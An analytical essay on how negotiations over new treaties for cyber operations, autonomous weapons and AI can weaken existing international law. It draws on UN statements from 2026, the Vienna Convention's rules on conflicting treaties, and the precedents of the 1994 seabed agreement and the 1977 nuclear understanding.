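# How negotiations for new technology treaties can weaken international law that already applies

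## Existing law, new technology and the meaning of dilution

At a United Nations meeting in New York on 22 July 2026, Russia argued for new international law on computer networks. It said the adoption of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which began as a Russian initiative and which 78 countries had signed since October 2025, was evidence of a demand for global treaties on digital space. It also said the peculiarities of digital space "do not allow automatic and full application" of existing law. This wording comes from an automatic transcript of the session, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). Earlier that morning, Costa Rica had said it hoped for shared understandings "without weakening existing norms".

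Governments often have good reasons to write a treaty when technology changes. But if they argue that a treaty is needed because existing rules do not cover a technology, they imply that a state using it today breaks no rule. Once talks open, every government at the table can also bargain over points that had seemed settled. The new treaty may be weaker than the old law, or the talks may produce no treaty and leave behind years of official statements that cast doubt on the old law. Both risks come up in talks on cyber security and autonomous weapons, and now in talks on artificial intelligence (AI).

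### How existing law binds a state

A treaty binds only the states that have agreed to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. Customary law consists of unwritten rules that states generally follow and accept as law, and these rules bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty containing them. The United States never ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that spells out the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, yet it accepts that duty as customary law.

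Customary international law has no single authoritative text. Lawyers identify it from what states do and what states believe the law requires of them (*opinio juris*), so official statements carry weight. Brazil reminded the July meeting of both elements, and added that a state does not accept behaviour merely by failing to protest against it. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counted only 37 states that had published positions on the law in cyberspace. The European Union counts more than 100 by including the joint positions of the EU and the African Union. Because so few governments have published their own positions, a handful that deny a rule applies can affect conclusions about what custom requires.

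Most general rules specify a kind of conduct or harm but not the instrument, so they apply to tools that nobody had imagined when diplomats drafted them. The UN Charter of 1945 prohibits force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence without listing weapons. Ukraine told the July meeting that the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the Charter applies "irrespective of the means" of attack. Portugal cited Article 19 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects people's right to share information and ideas in print, in art or through "any other media" and so covers the internet without amendment. In the laws of war, Article 36 of the 1977 protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to check whether its use would break the law.

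Four bodies of law matter most here. The UN Charter governs when states may use force and how they must settle disputes, and related duties require them to respect other states' sovereignty and stay out of their internal affairs. International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties may fight an armed conflict and protects people who take no part in it. Human rights law sets out what a state owes to individuals, including privacy and free expression. The law of state responsibility determines when a state must answer for a breach. In July, South Africa gave a working definition under which a cyber operation is wrongful when it is attributable to a state under international law and breaches one of that state's obligations.

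The UN first explicitly recognised in 2013 that international law, and the Charter in particular, applies to states' use of information and communications technologies (ICTs, the UN's term for computers and networks). In *International law*, Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) trace that recognition to a small expert group and note that a working group open to all UN members reaffirmed it by consensus in 2021. Australia's delegation therefore treats the matter as settled, saying that "All States have agreed" on it (Permanent Mission of Australia to the UN, *Australian Statement on International Law*, 2026). Venezuela told the same meeting that no universal opinion exists.

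Part of this dispute is about how the law applies. New Zealand pointed out that states agree that a coercive cyber operation breaches the rule against intervention, but have not settled where coercion begins. A rule can therefore apply to a technology and still leave hard questions open. States have to answer those questions, and their answers can clarify the rule or weaken it.

### Three ways to weaken a rule

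Dilution here means a loss in the content, reach or authority of an existing rule, caused by a new negotiation or text. For example, few governments would openly dispute that the parties to an armed conflict must respect and protect hospitals, but negotiating a treaty on cyber operations in war could dilute that rule.

They might agree to forbid cyber operations that destroy hospital equipment. The existing duty is arguably wider, and also rules out locking the staff out of patient records. If states come to treat the new sentence as the whole of the rule, the duty has lost *content*. (Whether the narrower sentence would legally prevail depends on the rules for conflicts between treaties.)

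Or states might agree to decide later how the protection of hospitals extends to cyber operations. The duty would still apply in full to missiles, but a state could read the agreement as reducing the duty's reach over malware. Gap claims, which hold that existing law does not cover a technology or does not cover it automatically, make this kind of loss more likely. Venezuela made one in July when it called international law and IHL "not automatically applicable" to cyberspace. It explained that the law does have some application there, but that states must explore how it applies. This position is milder than it first sounds, though a state accused of a violation could rely heavily on the word "automatically".

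The talks might also fail after several governments have put on record their doubts about whether the duty applies. Its wording and formal reach would stay the same, but its *authority* would suffer. A military lawyer advising a commander that an operation would be illegal would have less to point to, as would a state accusing another of a breach. In July, Switzerland raised a similar concern on behalf of 33 states, calling it "especially regrettable" that the 2025 final report of the previous UN cyber forum did not retain explicit language on IHL.

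Authority is the hardest of these losses to measure. Omitting a paragraph from a report does not repeal any law, and the law may be gaining support elsewhere. In 2024, for example, the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted a resolution on protecting civilians from ICT activities in war.

A state that refuses a new prohibition, or strikes from a draft a duty that existing law never contained, leaves the law where it was. But states disagree about which duties existing law contains. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) relays an American newspaper report, based on anonymous sources, that in September 2026 US and Russian diplomats deleted phrases from a UN text on autonomous weapons that required the systems to work in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Those who think IHL already demands this, because nobody can lawfully aim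 a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict, will see a loss of authority, while those who think the phrase was new will see a failed proposal.

### Honest updating, and the evidence on motive

New rules can also strengthen old ones. In 1995 states adopted a protocol that bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban added to the general rule against unnecessary suffering, which still governs every other weapon. Brazil defended this pattern in July, saying that it sees no contradiction between existing law and an eventual *lex specialis*, a rule made for one particular subject, and that states may yet need specific obligations on cyberspace for clarity.

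Cameroon gave the most careful account of how states might arrive at new obligations. In its view, they should not presume that gaps exist. They should study practice, the applicable principles and how the technology works in operation, and consider new obligations only if they conclude together that existing law covers some situations insufficiently. Malawi would first find out whether the difficulty lies in the law or in states' ability to understand and carry it out. A useful sign of whether a proposal would update existing law or weaken it is what the proposer accepts as binding in the meantime. A government that accepts a rule as binding now and wants a stricter one is seeking to update the law, while one that says the rule will bind only after a future treaty adapts it has already claimed some freedom from the rule, even if the treaty is never concluded.

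Motive is harder to establish, since governments rarely announce that they want a weaker rule. The best place to start is the proposed text, because anyone can compare it with existing law. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* reports that in the cybercrime talks Russia sought a treaty against "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", and got one that covers hacking and fraud. Offences of the kind Russia proposed would have been hard to reconcile with the right to free expression. Deletions are nearly as good evidence as proposals, if one can show that the deleted words restated existing law. Even then, a diplomat may have an innocent reason for a deletion, such as a belief that the words were superfluous.

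The proposer's conduct under the current rule is weaker evidence of whether the law has a gap. In July, just after naming Russia's war against Ukraine, France complained that the "most fervent defenders of a new treaty" are the states now trampling on existing law. The charge is relevant to whether those states can be trusted, but it does not show that the law has no gap. Others make similar charges against different states. At the same meeting, China urged major countries, without naming any, to give up "exceptionalism or selective application" of the rules.

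Vague rules and long negotiations harm small states more than large ones. Kiribati, with about 120,000 people and a delegation of three, told the meeting that it can neither deter nor retaliate, and that international law is its only defence. It had also sat through three years of negotiations on the Cybercrime Convention, which took up nearly all of the delegation's capacity, and afterwards its networks "were not one day better defended". Large states therefore have an opportunity to benefit, but this doesn't show bad faith, since plenty of states benefit from proposals they make in good faith.

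### When "existing law is enough" serves to avoid new limits

South Korea's opposite argument, that existing law is a sufficient foundation for cyberspace and states should focus on applying it, needs the same scrutiny. It may be right, but a state can also favour existing law because it is general, because nobody enforces it, or because a specific rule would constrain that state. *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, from the Russian think tank PIR Center, interprets the cyber talks this way. It describes a long contest between Russia, which wants binding rules, and other states, which are reluctant to accept such restrictions and substitute soft law (standards with no binding force).

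In its July statement, for example, Israel affirmed that existing law applies to cyberspace and concluded that a binding instrument is unnecessary. It also warned against assuming that rules made for physical domains apply in the same way to cyberspace, and asked for caution in declaring any position to be the law. Its reasons have some force, since data has little physical form and states disagree widely. But if a state took both positions to their limit, it would have no new rules to follow, and it would be rather unclear how the existing ones applied.

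In New York in July, Russia held that existing law does not fully fit digital space. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November of the same year, at a Geneva conference on weapons, Russia contended that existing IHL already governs autonomous technologies. Ireland and New Zealand switched the other way. In July Ireland called new binding rules for cyberspace "premature" and New Zealand opposed them until all states can engage with the existing framework, but in November both belonged to a group of seven countries that led the push for a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Such a switch need not be bad faith, because the two technologies differ and a government may reasonably want a treaty for one and not for the other. The more telling difference is that in July Ireland called the application of existing law to cyberspace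 "an objective legal fact", whereas Russia denied that it applies in full.

### The forums and the consensus rule

The cyber talks take place mainly at the UN in New York, where the subject has been on the General Assembly's agenda since the late 1990s. Six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), small bodies of national experts, worked on it. Two Open-Ended Working Groups (OEWGs), open to all member states, also worked on it. The second OEWG ended in 2025, and the Global Mechanism took over as the first permanent forum. It held its first substantive session in July 2026. Its agenda covers how existing law applies, whether gaps exist and whether to draft additional binding obligations "if appropriate", so both supporters and opponents of a new treaty can cite it. A separate UN committee drafted the Cybercrime Convention.

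States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. The CCW, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, is a framework to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. A dedicated GGE has discussed autonomous weapons for years, and in November 2026 the parties gave it two more years to draft an instrument, leaving open whether it will be binding.

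Governments discuss AI governance in several forums. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI governance in 2025. Governments have also met since 2023 at a series of AI summits, whose declarations are voluntary.

Under the consensus rule, a text passes without a vote if no participating state objects, so any one state can block it. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how this affected the CCW conference in November. A clear majority had backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all of the mandate's operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the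 text still contained the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Three weeks earlier, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, but even a majority of that size cannot override an objection under the consensus rule.

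The consensus rule protects existing law, since a treaty that loosened it would need the consent of the states that rely on it. But a single objection can also keep a well-established rule out of a report. Brazil implied this when it said that, of all the topics in the cyber talks, international law is the one where consensus reports "least reflect the richness of our debates". At the Global Mechanism's organising session in March 2026, Russia insisted that all decisions be made by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Senegal proposed at the same session that reports should document disagreement as well as agreement, so that a record survives even when consensus fails. In July, Ireland asked for something similar, a record of the points on which states' views are converging, "to accurately capture the balance of views in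 this room".

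## How a later treaty can weaken an earlier rule

If states wrote a treaty that forbade only malware that destroys hospital equipment, the older and wider duty to protect hospitals would still formally exist. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties, would largely determine which of the two a court applied. Conflicts between a country's own laws are usually easy to resolve because its parliament can repeal earlier statutes. International law has no central legislator, and a scholarly commentary on the Convention, *Article 30. Application of successive treaties relating to the same subject matter*, attributes the difficulty of treaty conflicts to this lack.

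Lawyers therefore first try to avoid a conflict. According to *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), by a study group of the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Vienna Convention, they should read all the rules on an issue as one compatible set, as far as possible. One rule has to give way to another only when that fails.

### When every party moves to the new treaty

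Under Article 59 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty ends if all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject and either intend the later one to govern the matter or write rules too incompatible to apply together. If the old treaty survives, under Article 30 it applies only where it is compatible with the new one. Suppose a group of countries must tell one another within a day about any serious accident at a chemical plant. All of them later sign a treaty on automated industry that allows a week if software was running the plant. The one-day limit would then apply only to plants run by people. If the countries had instead written a complete new system for reporting accidents, a lawyer could argue that they had ended the old agreement altogether.

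This kind of weakening happens openly, because every state that loses a right has to agree to give it up. It is also nearly impossible for the most important treaties. Every state is a party to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, for example, so every state would have to join the treaty that replaced them.

The Vienna Convention does not define when two treaties are on the same subject, and it can be hard to tell. An AI treaty is about a tool, whereas most older treaties are about a kind of harm or conduct. The International Law Commission gives a later date most weight when both treaties belong to the same regime, meaning that they share institutions or pursue similar aims. When they belong to different regimes, the date need not create any presumption about which prevails, and states should try to carry out both. So a treaty to promote trade in AI services would not prevail over the privacy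 article of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights just because it is sixty years newer.

### Ten states and a looser treaty

More often, only some parties to the old treaty ratify the new one. Under Article 30, states that have joined the new treaty follow it in their dealings with each other. Between a state that has joined and one that has not, the old treaty still applies, because it is the only one they share. This reflects the principle in Article 34 that a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that has not consented to it.

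Suppose ten states have a treaty that requires each to pay for any damage its government's computer systems cause in another member's territory, even if no one was negligent. Six of them, A to F, then ratify an AI treaty under which a government pays for damage by an AI system only if its officials were negligent. The other four, G to J, do not ratify it. A faulty AI system belonging to A's government then shuts down power stations in both B and G. A must compensate G even if A's officials were not negligent, but it owes B nothing unless B can prove that they were.

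Ten states make 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2). The negligence rule now applies to the 15 pairs among the six ratifying states (6 × 5 ÷ 2), and the strict rule still applies to the other 30. In 24 of those 30, only one state has ratified (6 × 4), and the remaining six are pairs among the four states that stayed out. The balance shifts quickly as more states join, because the negligence rule then applies between each new member and every state that joined before it.

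| States that ratify the looser treaty | Pairs under the looser rule | Pairs under the strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 30 |
| 7 | 21 | 24 |
| 8 | 28 | 17 |
| 9 | 36 | 9 |
| 10 | 45 | 0 |

Once eight states have ratified the later treaty, its looser rule governs most of the relationships between the states, even though the strict treaty has lost no members and its text is unchanged.

The six must also have been free to make this arrangement. Article 41 lets some parties change a treaty among themselves if the treaty provides for it. If the treaty neither provides for it nor prohibits it, the change must not affect the other parties' rights and obligations or undermine the purpose of the treaty as a whole. The compensation deal probably meets these conditions, since G can still claim everything it could before. It might not if the ten had set up a common insurance fund and the six were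 now paying less into it. The International Law Commission says a few willing states commonly use such side agreements to take more far-reaching measures than the original treaty requires. Article 41 can also cover agreements to do less, but these are more likely to undermine the treaty's purpose.

Sometimes a state cannot honour both treaties. It then risks being held responsible for breaking one, and the Commission believes no general rule can determine which one it should honour.

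### Duties that states do not owe in pairs

The compensation example works because each debt is owed by one government to another, and B is free to accept less. Many of the rules that matter most for AI are different. Suppose the same ten states have promised one another not to detain anyone arbitrarily, and that this rules out detaining people based on a computer's prediction. Six of them then adopt an AI treaty that lets police hold a person for a week if software gives her a high risk score.

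If each pair of states had its own rule, A would owe B the loose duty and G the strict one. But when A's police have a woman in a cell, they either hold her or release her, and cannot do one for B and the other for G. G may insist that A keep the original promise to everyone in A's territory, including A's own citizens, even though B, C, D, E and F have agreed to something else. None of the 15 pairs among the six states has really moved to a looser rule, because the six had no power to give up a protection that belongs to other people and that the other four states are entitled to see respected.

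Lawyers call duties of this kind obligations *erga omnes*, Latin for "towards all". The International Law Commission explains that every state has a legal interest in them and may hold a violator responsible. Some are owed to the whole international community and others to all the parties to a particular treaty. The Commission's examples include certain duties on basic human rights and the first article of each Geneva Convention, which requires every party to respect the Convention and ensure respect for it. The Commission also cites *Slivenko v. Latvia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights found in 2002 that Latvia could not use an earlier treaty with Russia to limit its duties under the European Convention on Human Rights. Latvia took on those duties after the treaty with Russia, so the case gives less support for the argument that a newer treaty cannot limit such duties.

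Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, a serious breach by one party normally allows others to suspend a treaty, but they may not suspend the parts of humanitarian treaties that protect people. For example, a state may not mistreat prisoners of war because the enemy has mistreated its own. The Geneva Conventions also forbid states from making special agreements that would reduce the protection the Conventions give to the people they cover.

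Enforcement is the weak point because G loses nothing when A detains one of A's own citizens, and may prefer to keep the relationship friendly. G would have more reason to complain if A owed it money. If G, H, I and J say nothing for several years, A will probably describe their silence as consent, an inference Brazil warned against at the UN in July 2026.

### How a specific rule affects a general one

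A state that wants more freedom may argue that the new treaty is more specific, rather than that it is later. The International Law Commission justifies the long-standing preference for the specific rule (*lex specialis*) on the ground that such a rule often fits the circumstances better and is closer to what the states intended. A specific rule can clarify, update or set aside a general rule, but the general rule normally stays valid. It guides the reading of the specific rule and applies in full to whatever that rule leaves out. On this view, the narrow sentence about malware would govern the destruction of hospital equipment, and the older duty would still forbid locking doctors out of patient records.

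The Commission also lists reasons for letting the general rule prevail, for instance that the specific rule would frustrate the purpose of the general rule or harm the people it benefits. These reasons weigh heavily in human rights and humanitarian law, where the beneficiaries do not take part in the negotiations.

The best-known use of the preference for more specific law comes from an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons by the UN's main court, the International Court of Justice (1996). The 1966 Covenant forbids taking life "arbitrarily". The Court held that this protection continues in war, but that the law of armed conflict, as the more specific law, determines which killings are arbitrary. A soldier who shoots an enemy soldier lawfully under that law therefore does not violate the right to life. Governments might argue that an AI treaty should likewise determine which automated decisions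 count as arbitrary. The comparison would be weak if the treaty had only a few vague articles, since the law of armed conflict is a long and detailed body of rules made to regulate killing in war.

A broader version of the argument failed in July 2025, when the International Court of Justice gave an opinion on climate change. Some high-emitting countries argued that the climate treaties take precedence in defining what states must do, according to IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025). In this view, the treaties were careful compromises that applying other law would upset. The Court replied that one rule takes precedence over another on the same subject only if the two are actually inconsistent or there is a discernible intention that one should exclude the other. It found neither, and added that the parties could have expressed such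 an intention had they wished.

McMenamin (2025), in *The ICJ Climate Advisory Opinion and Systemic Integration*, notes that the Court extended states' responsibility to the production of fossil fuels as well as their consumption. McMenamin thinks the opinion might have been much narrower if the Court had found that the climate treaties displaced other law. Foster, in *Reading International Law Harmoniously*, expects the opinion to leave states far less room to argue that a specialised treaty is the only law that applies.

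That is probably right for treaties that say nothing about their relation to other law. But the opinion is advisory, and its reasoning would help a government that managed to write an exclusion into a treaty. The Court also relied on references to other rules in the preambles of the climate treaties. Negotiators who delete such references, or refuse a savings clause (an article leaving other obligations intact), weaken the case for the older law even if they don't defeat it.

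### Later agreement and practice

States can also change what a treaty means without writing a new one. Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of any later agreement between the parties about its meaning, and of later practice that establishes such an agreement. For example, the parties to a privacy treaty could adopt a conference statement that software scanning private messages does not interfere with privacy until a human reads them. No parliament would have to ratify the statement, and the treaty's wording would stay the same. But a court deciding whether mass scanning is lawful would have to consider the statement, and might well base its decision on it.

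The main safeguard is that the agreement must be between *the parties*, so the six states in the earlier example cannot redefine arbitrary detention for all ten. This makes forums open to every UN member important, because a text on the UN Charter that all of them accept by consensus is much stronger evidence of the parties' understanding than a text from a small group. Deleting a sentence from a draft is less useful to a state that wants a narrower reading, because it is hard to infer a shared understanding from missing text.

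Article 31(3) also requires interpreters to consider other relevant rules that bind the parties. This mostly protects existing law. The International Law Commission presumes that states which sign a treaty refer to custom on whatever the treaty leaves unsettled, and do not intend to contradict generally recognised principles. But it also accepts that later rules can affect an older treaty, especially one with open or evolving terms. It cites a 1997 judgment on a dispute over dams on the Danube, in which the International Court of Justice held that a treaty between Hungary and Slovakia had to incorporate newer environmental standards. Those standards made the treaty more protective, but if states agreed on lower standards for AI, a lawyer could use the same method to argue for a less protective reading of an older treaty.

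### Reading a ban as permission for the rest

Governments can also argue that negotiators who banned one use of a technology in a treaty must have meant to allow the others. Supporters and opponents of this inference can both cite the 1996 opinion.

When the UN General Assembly asked whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is ever permitted, the International Court of Justice first looked for rules specific to nuclear weapons. It reasoned that a weapon becomes illegal because a rule prohibits it, not because no rule authorises it. States had banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993 through separate treaties. Many treaties limited the possession, testing or deployment of nuclear weapons, and in a few regional arrangements states promised not to use them against countries in Latin America or the South Pacific.

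Opponents of nuclear weapons said these treaties together showed that a complete ban was emerging. Defenders called this illogical. They argued that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, by accepting that five states possess such weapons, implies that those states may sometimes use them. The Court concluded that the treaties might foreshadow a general ban but did not amount to one. Even under the regional promises, nuclear powers had reserved the right to use the weapons in some circumstances, and no party had objected. By eleven votes to three, the judges found no comprehensive and universal prohibition.

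The campaign to ban nuclear weapons also supplied an argument that no ban yet existed. In a 1961 resolution, the General Assembly declared nuclear weapons illegal by applying general customary principles to them. The Court inferred that no specific customary ban existed, since otherwise the Assembly could simply have cited it. It also noted that a large majority voted every year for resolutions requesting a treaty to prohibit use. The Court saw in these votes a desire to take "a significant step forward", and so treated them as evidence of where states wanted the law to go. Supporters had protested that the resolutions only confirmed existing law. People who want a ban on some use of AI face the same difficulty, because arguing for one more carefully makes it easier for others to say that none exists yet.

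However, existing rules can apply to a weapon that no treaty specifically bans. The negotiators of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions did not address nuclear weapons, but the International Court of Justice held that no legal conclusion followed from this. Although most of IHL predates nuclear weapons, the Court found that it covers every kind of weapon, including future ones, because excluding some weapons would defeat its purpose of protecting human beings. The Court also relied on the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and protects civilians and combatants through custom, humanity and public conscience in cases that no treaty covers.

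No government argued before the Court that nuclear weapons were too new for the rules to cover. Russia's lawyers submitted in 1995 that the limits on means of warfare "definitely also extend to nuclear weapons". In its July 2026 statement on digital space, however, Russia relied on novelty, an argument it had not needed in 1995. The two positions don't flatly contradict each other, because the 2026 statement concerned a wider body of law and computer networks are not a weapon.

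The judges agreed unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons must comply with IHL, but split seven to seven on what that meant in practice. With President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote, the Court held that such use would generally be illegal, but that it could not say whether this was true in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. That undecided case is a good argument for specific treaties. The Court observed that new weapons had made some specific prohibitions necessary over the past century without calling the old principles into question.

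For AI, then, a treaty forbidding computers to launch nuclear missiles would be fair evidence that no specific ban covered software that selects artillery targets, but no evidence that an army may legally use such software without distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

### Custom beside the treaty

Customary law survives even when states put the same rule into a treaty, as the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The case concerned American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction on a condition that kept the judges from applying multilateral treaties such as the UN Charter. It argued that Nicaragua's claims under customary law failed too, because the Charter's provisions "subsume and supervene" the customary rules on the use of force.

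The Court disagreed, pointing out that the Charter does not cover all the law on the use of force. Article 51 mentions an "inherent" right of self-defence, which must come from somewhere other than the Charter, and the requirement that self-defence be proportionate appears only in custom. Even where a treaty rule and a customary rule have the same content, they remain separate. If one state seriously violates a treaty, another party may be entitled to suspend it, but that party must still obey the identical customary rule. Similarly, under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, leaving a treaty doesn't release a state from duties it has independently of the treaty.

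Custom offers limited protection against a looser treaty, because two states can usually agree to depart from a customary rule in their dealings with each other. The International Law Commission notes that treaties often act as the specific rule in relation to custom. In the compensation example, A and B could agree to drop a customary duty to pay, just as they dropped the treaty duty. G, which signed nothing, would keep its customary claim.

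Treaties can also change customary law. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice found that the customary law on the use of force had developed under the UN Charter's influence for four decades. In principle, a weak AI treaty with 150 members could lower the customary standard in the same way, even for states that never joined. Ratifications alone would not be enough, because the Court required general practice to confirm what states say they accept as law.

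It also explained that a customary rule can survive frequent violations if other states generally treat them as breaches and not as signs of a new rule. A state that appears to break a rule but claims an exception to it confirms the rule, whether or not the exception applies. For example, a government that disables another country's power grid by computer and claims self-defence accepts that the prohibition on force covers what it did. A government that claims a gap in the law, by saying that the prohibition does not automatically apply to computer operations, does not accept this. Its claim can therefore damage the rule more than an ordinary violation does, even if it never carries out an attack.

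### Why open displacement is rare

There are a few rules that no treaty can override. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm (*jus cogens*), a rule that the international community as a whole accepts as allowing no exceptions. The International Law Commission lists the most frequently cited ones as the prohibitions of aggression, slavery, genocide, racial discrimination, apartheid and torture, the basic rules of IHL, and the right of peoples to self-determination. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter duties also prevail over conflicting duties under another treaty, though the other treaty remains valid for everything else.

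Most international law is not peremptory, and it is not always clear which rules are. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the fundamental rules of international humanitarian law "intransgressible", but declined to say whether they were peremptory because the General Assembly had not asked. States can change much of the law on privacy, cross-border damage and state responsibility by agreement.

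Even so, a government that wanted an AI treaty to replace existing law outright would face several obstacles. States that did not join the treaty would keep their rights, and customary law would continue to apply alongside it. A few states could not agree among themselves to set aside duties owed to everyone, and a clause that openly permitted torture or aggression would be void. Governments rarely propose such a clause because it is easier to leave the old rule in place and argue about what it means.

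Suppose an AI treaty requires "appropriate human involvement" before an automated system refuses someone asylum, while an older human rights treaty forbids arbitrary refusals. A judge trying to reconcile the two could decide that human involvement is appropriate only if it is enough to prevent arbitrary refusals, which would make the new rule stricter. She could instead decide that a refusal isn't arbitrary as long as an official glanced at the screen before confirming it. Both readings avoid a conflict, but under the second the older treaty protects asylum seekers less than before, even though no state has withdrawn from it or amended it.

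## Earlier cases in seabed mining, nuclear weapons and cluster munitions

Governments occasionally replace an older rule openly. In July 1994 the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that cancelled parts of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, including a duty to share technology. The convention was then less than four months from entering into force.

### The seabed agreement of 1994

The 1982 Convention declares the seabed beyond national waters the "common heritage of mankind". Mining companies wanted the nodules there, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Few countries had the equipment to collect them, and poorer countries feared that those few would take everything. The Convention therefore created an International Seabed Authority to issue mining contracts and gave it a mining company, the Enterprise. Each contractor had to propose an area big enough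 for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or for developing countries.

Mining a reserved site requires machinery, so Article 5 of Annex III to the Convention obliged every contractor to sell or license its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Authority asked and the Enterprise could not find an equivalent on the open market. Developing countries that applied to mine reserved sites could claim the same right. The duty would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production, and a contractor that refused risked a fine or the loss of its contract.

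The United States voted against the Convention in 1982. President Ronald Reagan had objected, among other things, to the compulsory transfer of private technology. Britain and West Germany declined to sign, and in 1984 eight industrial countries agreed to respect one another's seabed claims. By late 1993 sixty countries had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later, but almost all were developing countries, and the main owners of mining technology had not ratified it.

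The 1994 agreement came out of informal consultations on the problem that the UN Secretary-General had been holding since 1990. Its section on technology (ChanRobles, *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI of the Convention*) provides that Annex III, article 5, which required contractors to sell their technology on request, "shall not apply". The Enterprise and developing countries must instead buy technology on the open market or obtain it through joint ventures. If that fails, the Authority may ask contractors and their governments to help. Contractors then need only cooperate, and governments undertake to cooperate "fully and effectively".

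The drafters made sure that only one version of the rules would apply. Under Article 2, the agreement and Part XI, the Convention's seabed chapter, form a single instrument, and the agreement prevails where they conflict. A state that joins the Convention now joins the agreement automatically. For states that had already ratified the Convention, a signature counted as full consent after a year unless the government objected. The drafters called the text an "implementation" agreement, which let them avoid the Convention's amendment procedure.

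According to vLex's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*, the agreement entered fully into force in July 1996 and has 151 parties, somewhat fewer than the Convention. Under the ordinary rules for successive treaties, early ratifiers of the Convention that never joined the agreement should keep their rights under article 5. Those rights have very little practical effect, because a single Authority issues every seabed contract on the 1994 terms.

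The earlier rule clearly lost content. But the agreement's supporters can argue that the rule would have achieved nothing anyway, because it bound only companies that took a contract from the Authority, and companies from outside states had no need to take one. The preamble, as Tax-Fin-Lex gives it, refers to political and economic changes, "including market-oriented approaches", and to the wish for universal participation. The General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Germany and Australia joined before the end of 1994, Japan and France in 1996, and Britain and Russia in 1997. No one can prove that they would have stayed out otherwise, but most of them had refused to join for more than a decade. Nobody was mining the deep seabed commercially in 1994, so the right that developing countries gave up had never produced a transfer.

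That reading is mostly convincing, but it is weakest on the United States, whose objections had shaped the agreement more than any other country's. The United States signed the agreement in 1994 but has never ratified it or the Convention. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining beyond national waters under a 1980 American statute, without going through the Authority. Developing countries had made their concession to all future members at once and could not withdraw it when the United States did not join.

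### The nuclear understanding of 1977

In the talks on Additional Protocol I, the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the nuclear powers sought an exemption rather than the repeal of a rule. They wanted the protocol's stricter rules on bombing not to apply to their nuclear plans, because a threat to destroy enemy cities in retaliation was hard to reconcile with a treaty that protects civilians.

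The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes IHL and wrote the first draft, had kept nuclear weapons out from the start. In 1956 it had proposed rules against weapons whose effects, including radioactivity, could escape the attacker's control, but governments let the proposal lapse. When it introduced the new draft in 1973, it said it did not intend to raise the problems of atomic, biological or chemical warfare. The conference that followed in 1974–1977 held no real debate on nuclear weapons.

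When the United States signed Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in December 1977, it declared that the protocol's rules "do not regulate or prohibit the use of nuclear weapons". Britain, which signed the same month, said the same of the "new rules introduced by the Protocol". Several NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own made similar declarations, as did France when it joined in 2001. India disagreed, telling the conference that the protocol's basic rules covered every category of weapon, including nuclear weapons. China and the Soviet Union later joined without making any declaration about nuclear weapons.

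The word "new" limits Britain's understanding to the rules the protocol added. The nuclear powers kept those rules, such as the ban on methods of war that cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, from applying to nuclear weapons. The UN Charter and older customary rules, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, still governed nuclear attacks.

Another addition, the protocol's ban on reprisals against civilians, mattered more to states that rely on nuclear deterrence. Reprisals are otherwise illegal attacks meant to force an enemy to stop its own violations. Suppose country A destroys several of country B's cities with nuclear weapons, and B threatens to do the same to A's. If the ban applies, B may not carry out the threat, whatever A has done. If it doesn't, B's lawyers can still argue that retaliation would be a lawful reprisal under older law, provided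 that it was a last resort, was proportionate and aimed to make A stop. That argument is weak, but these states did not want to lose it.

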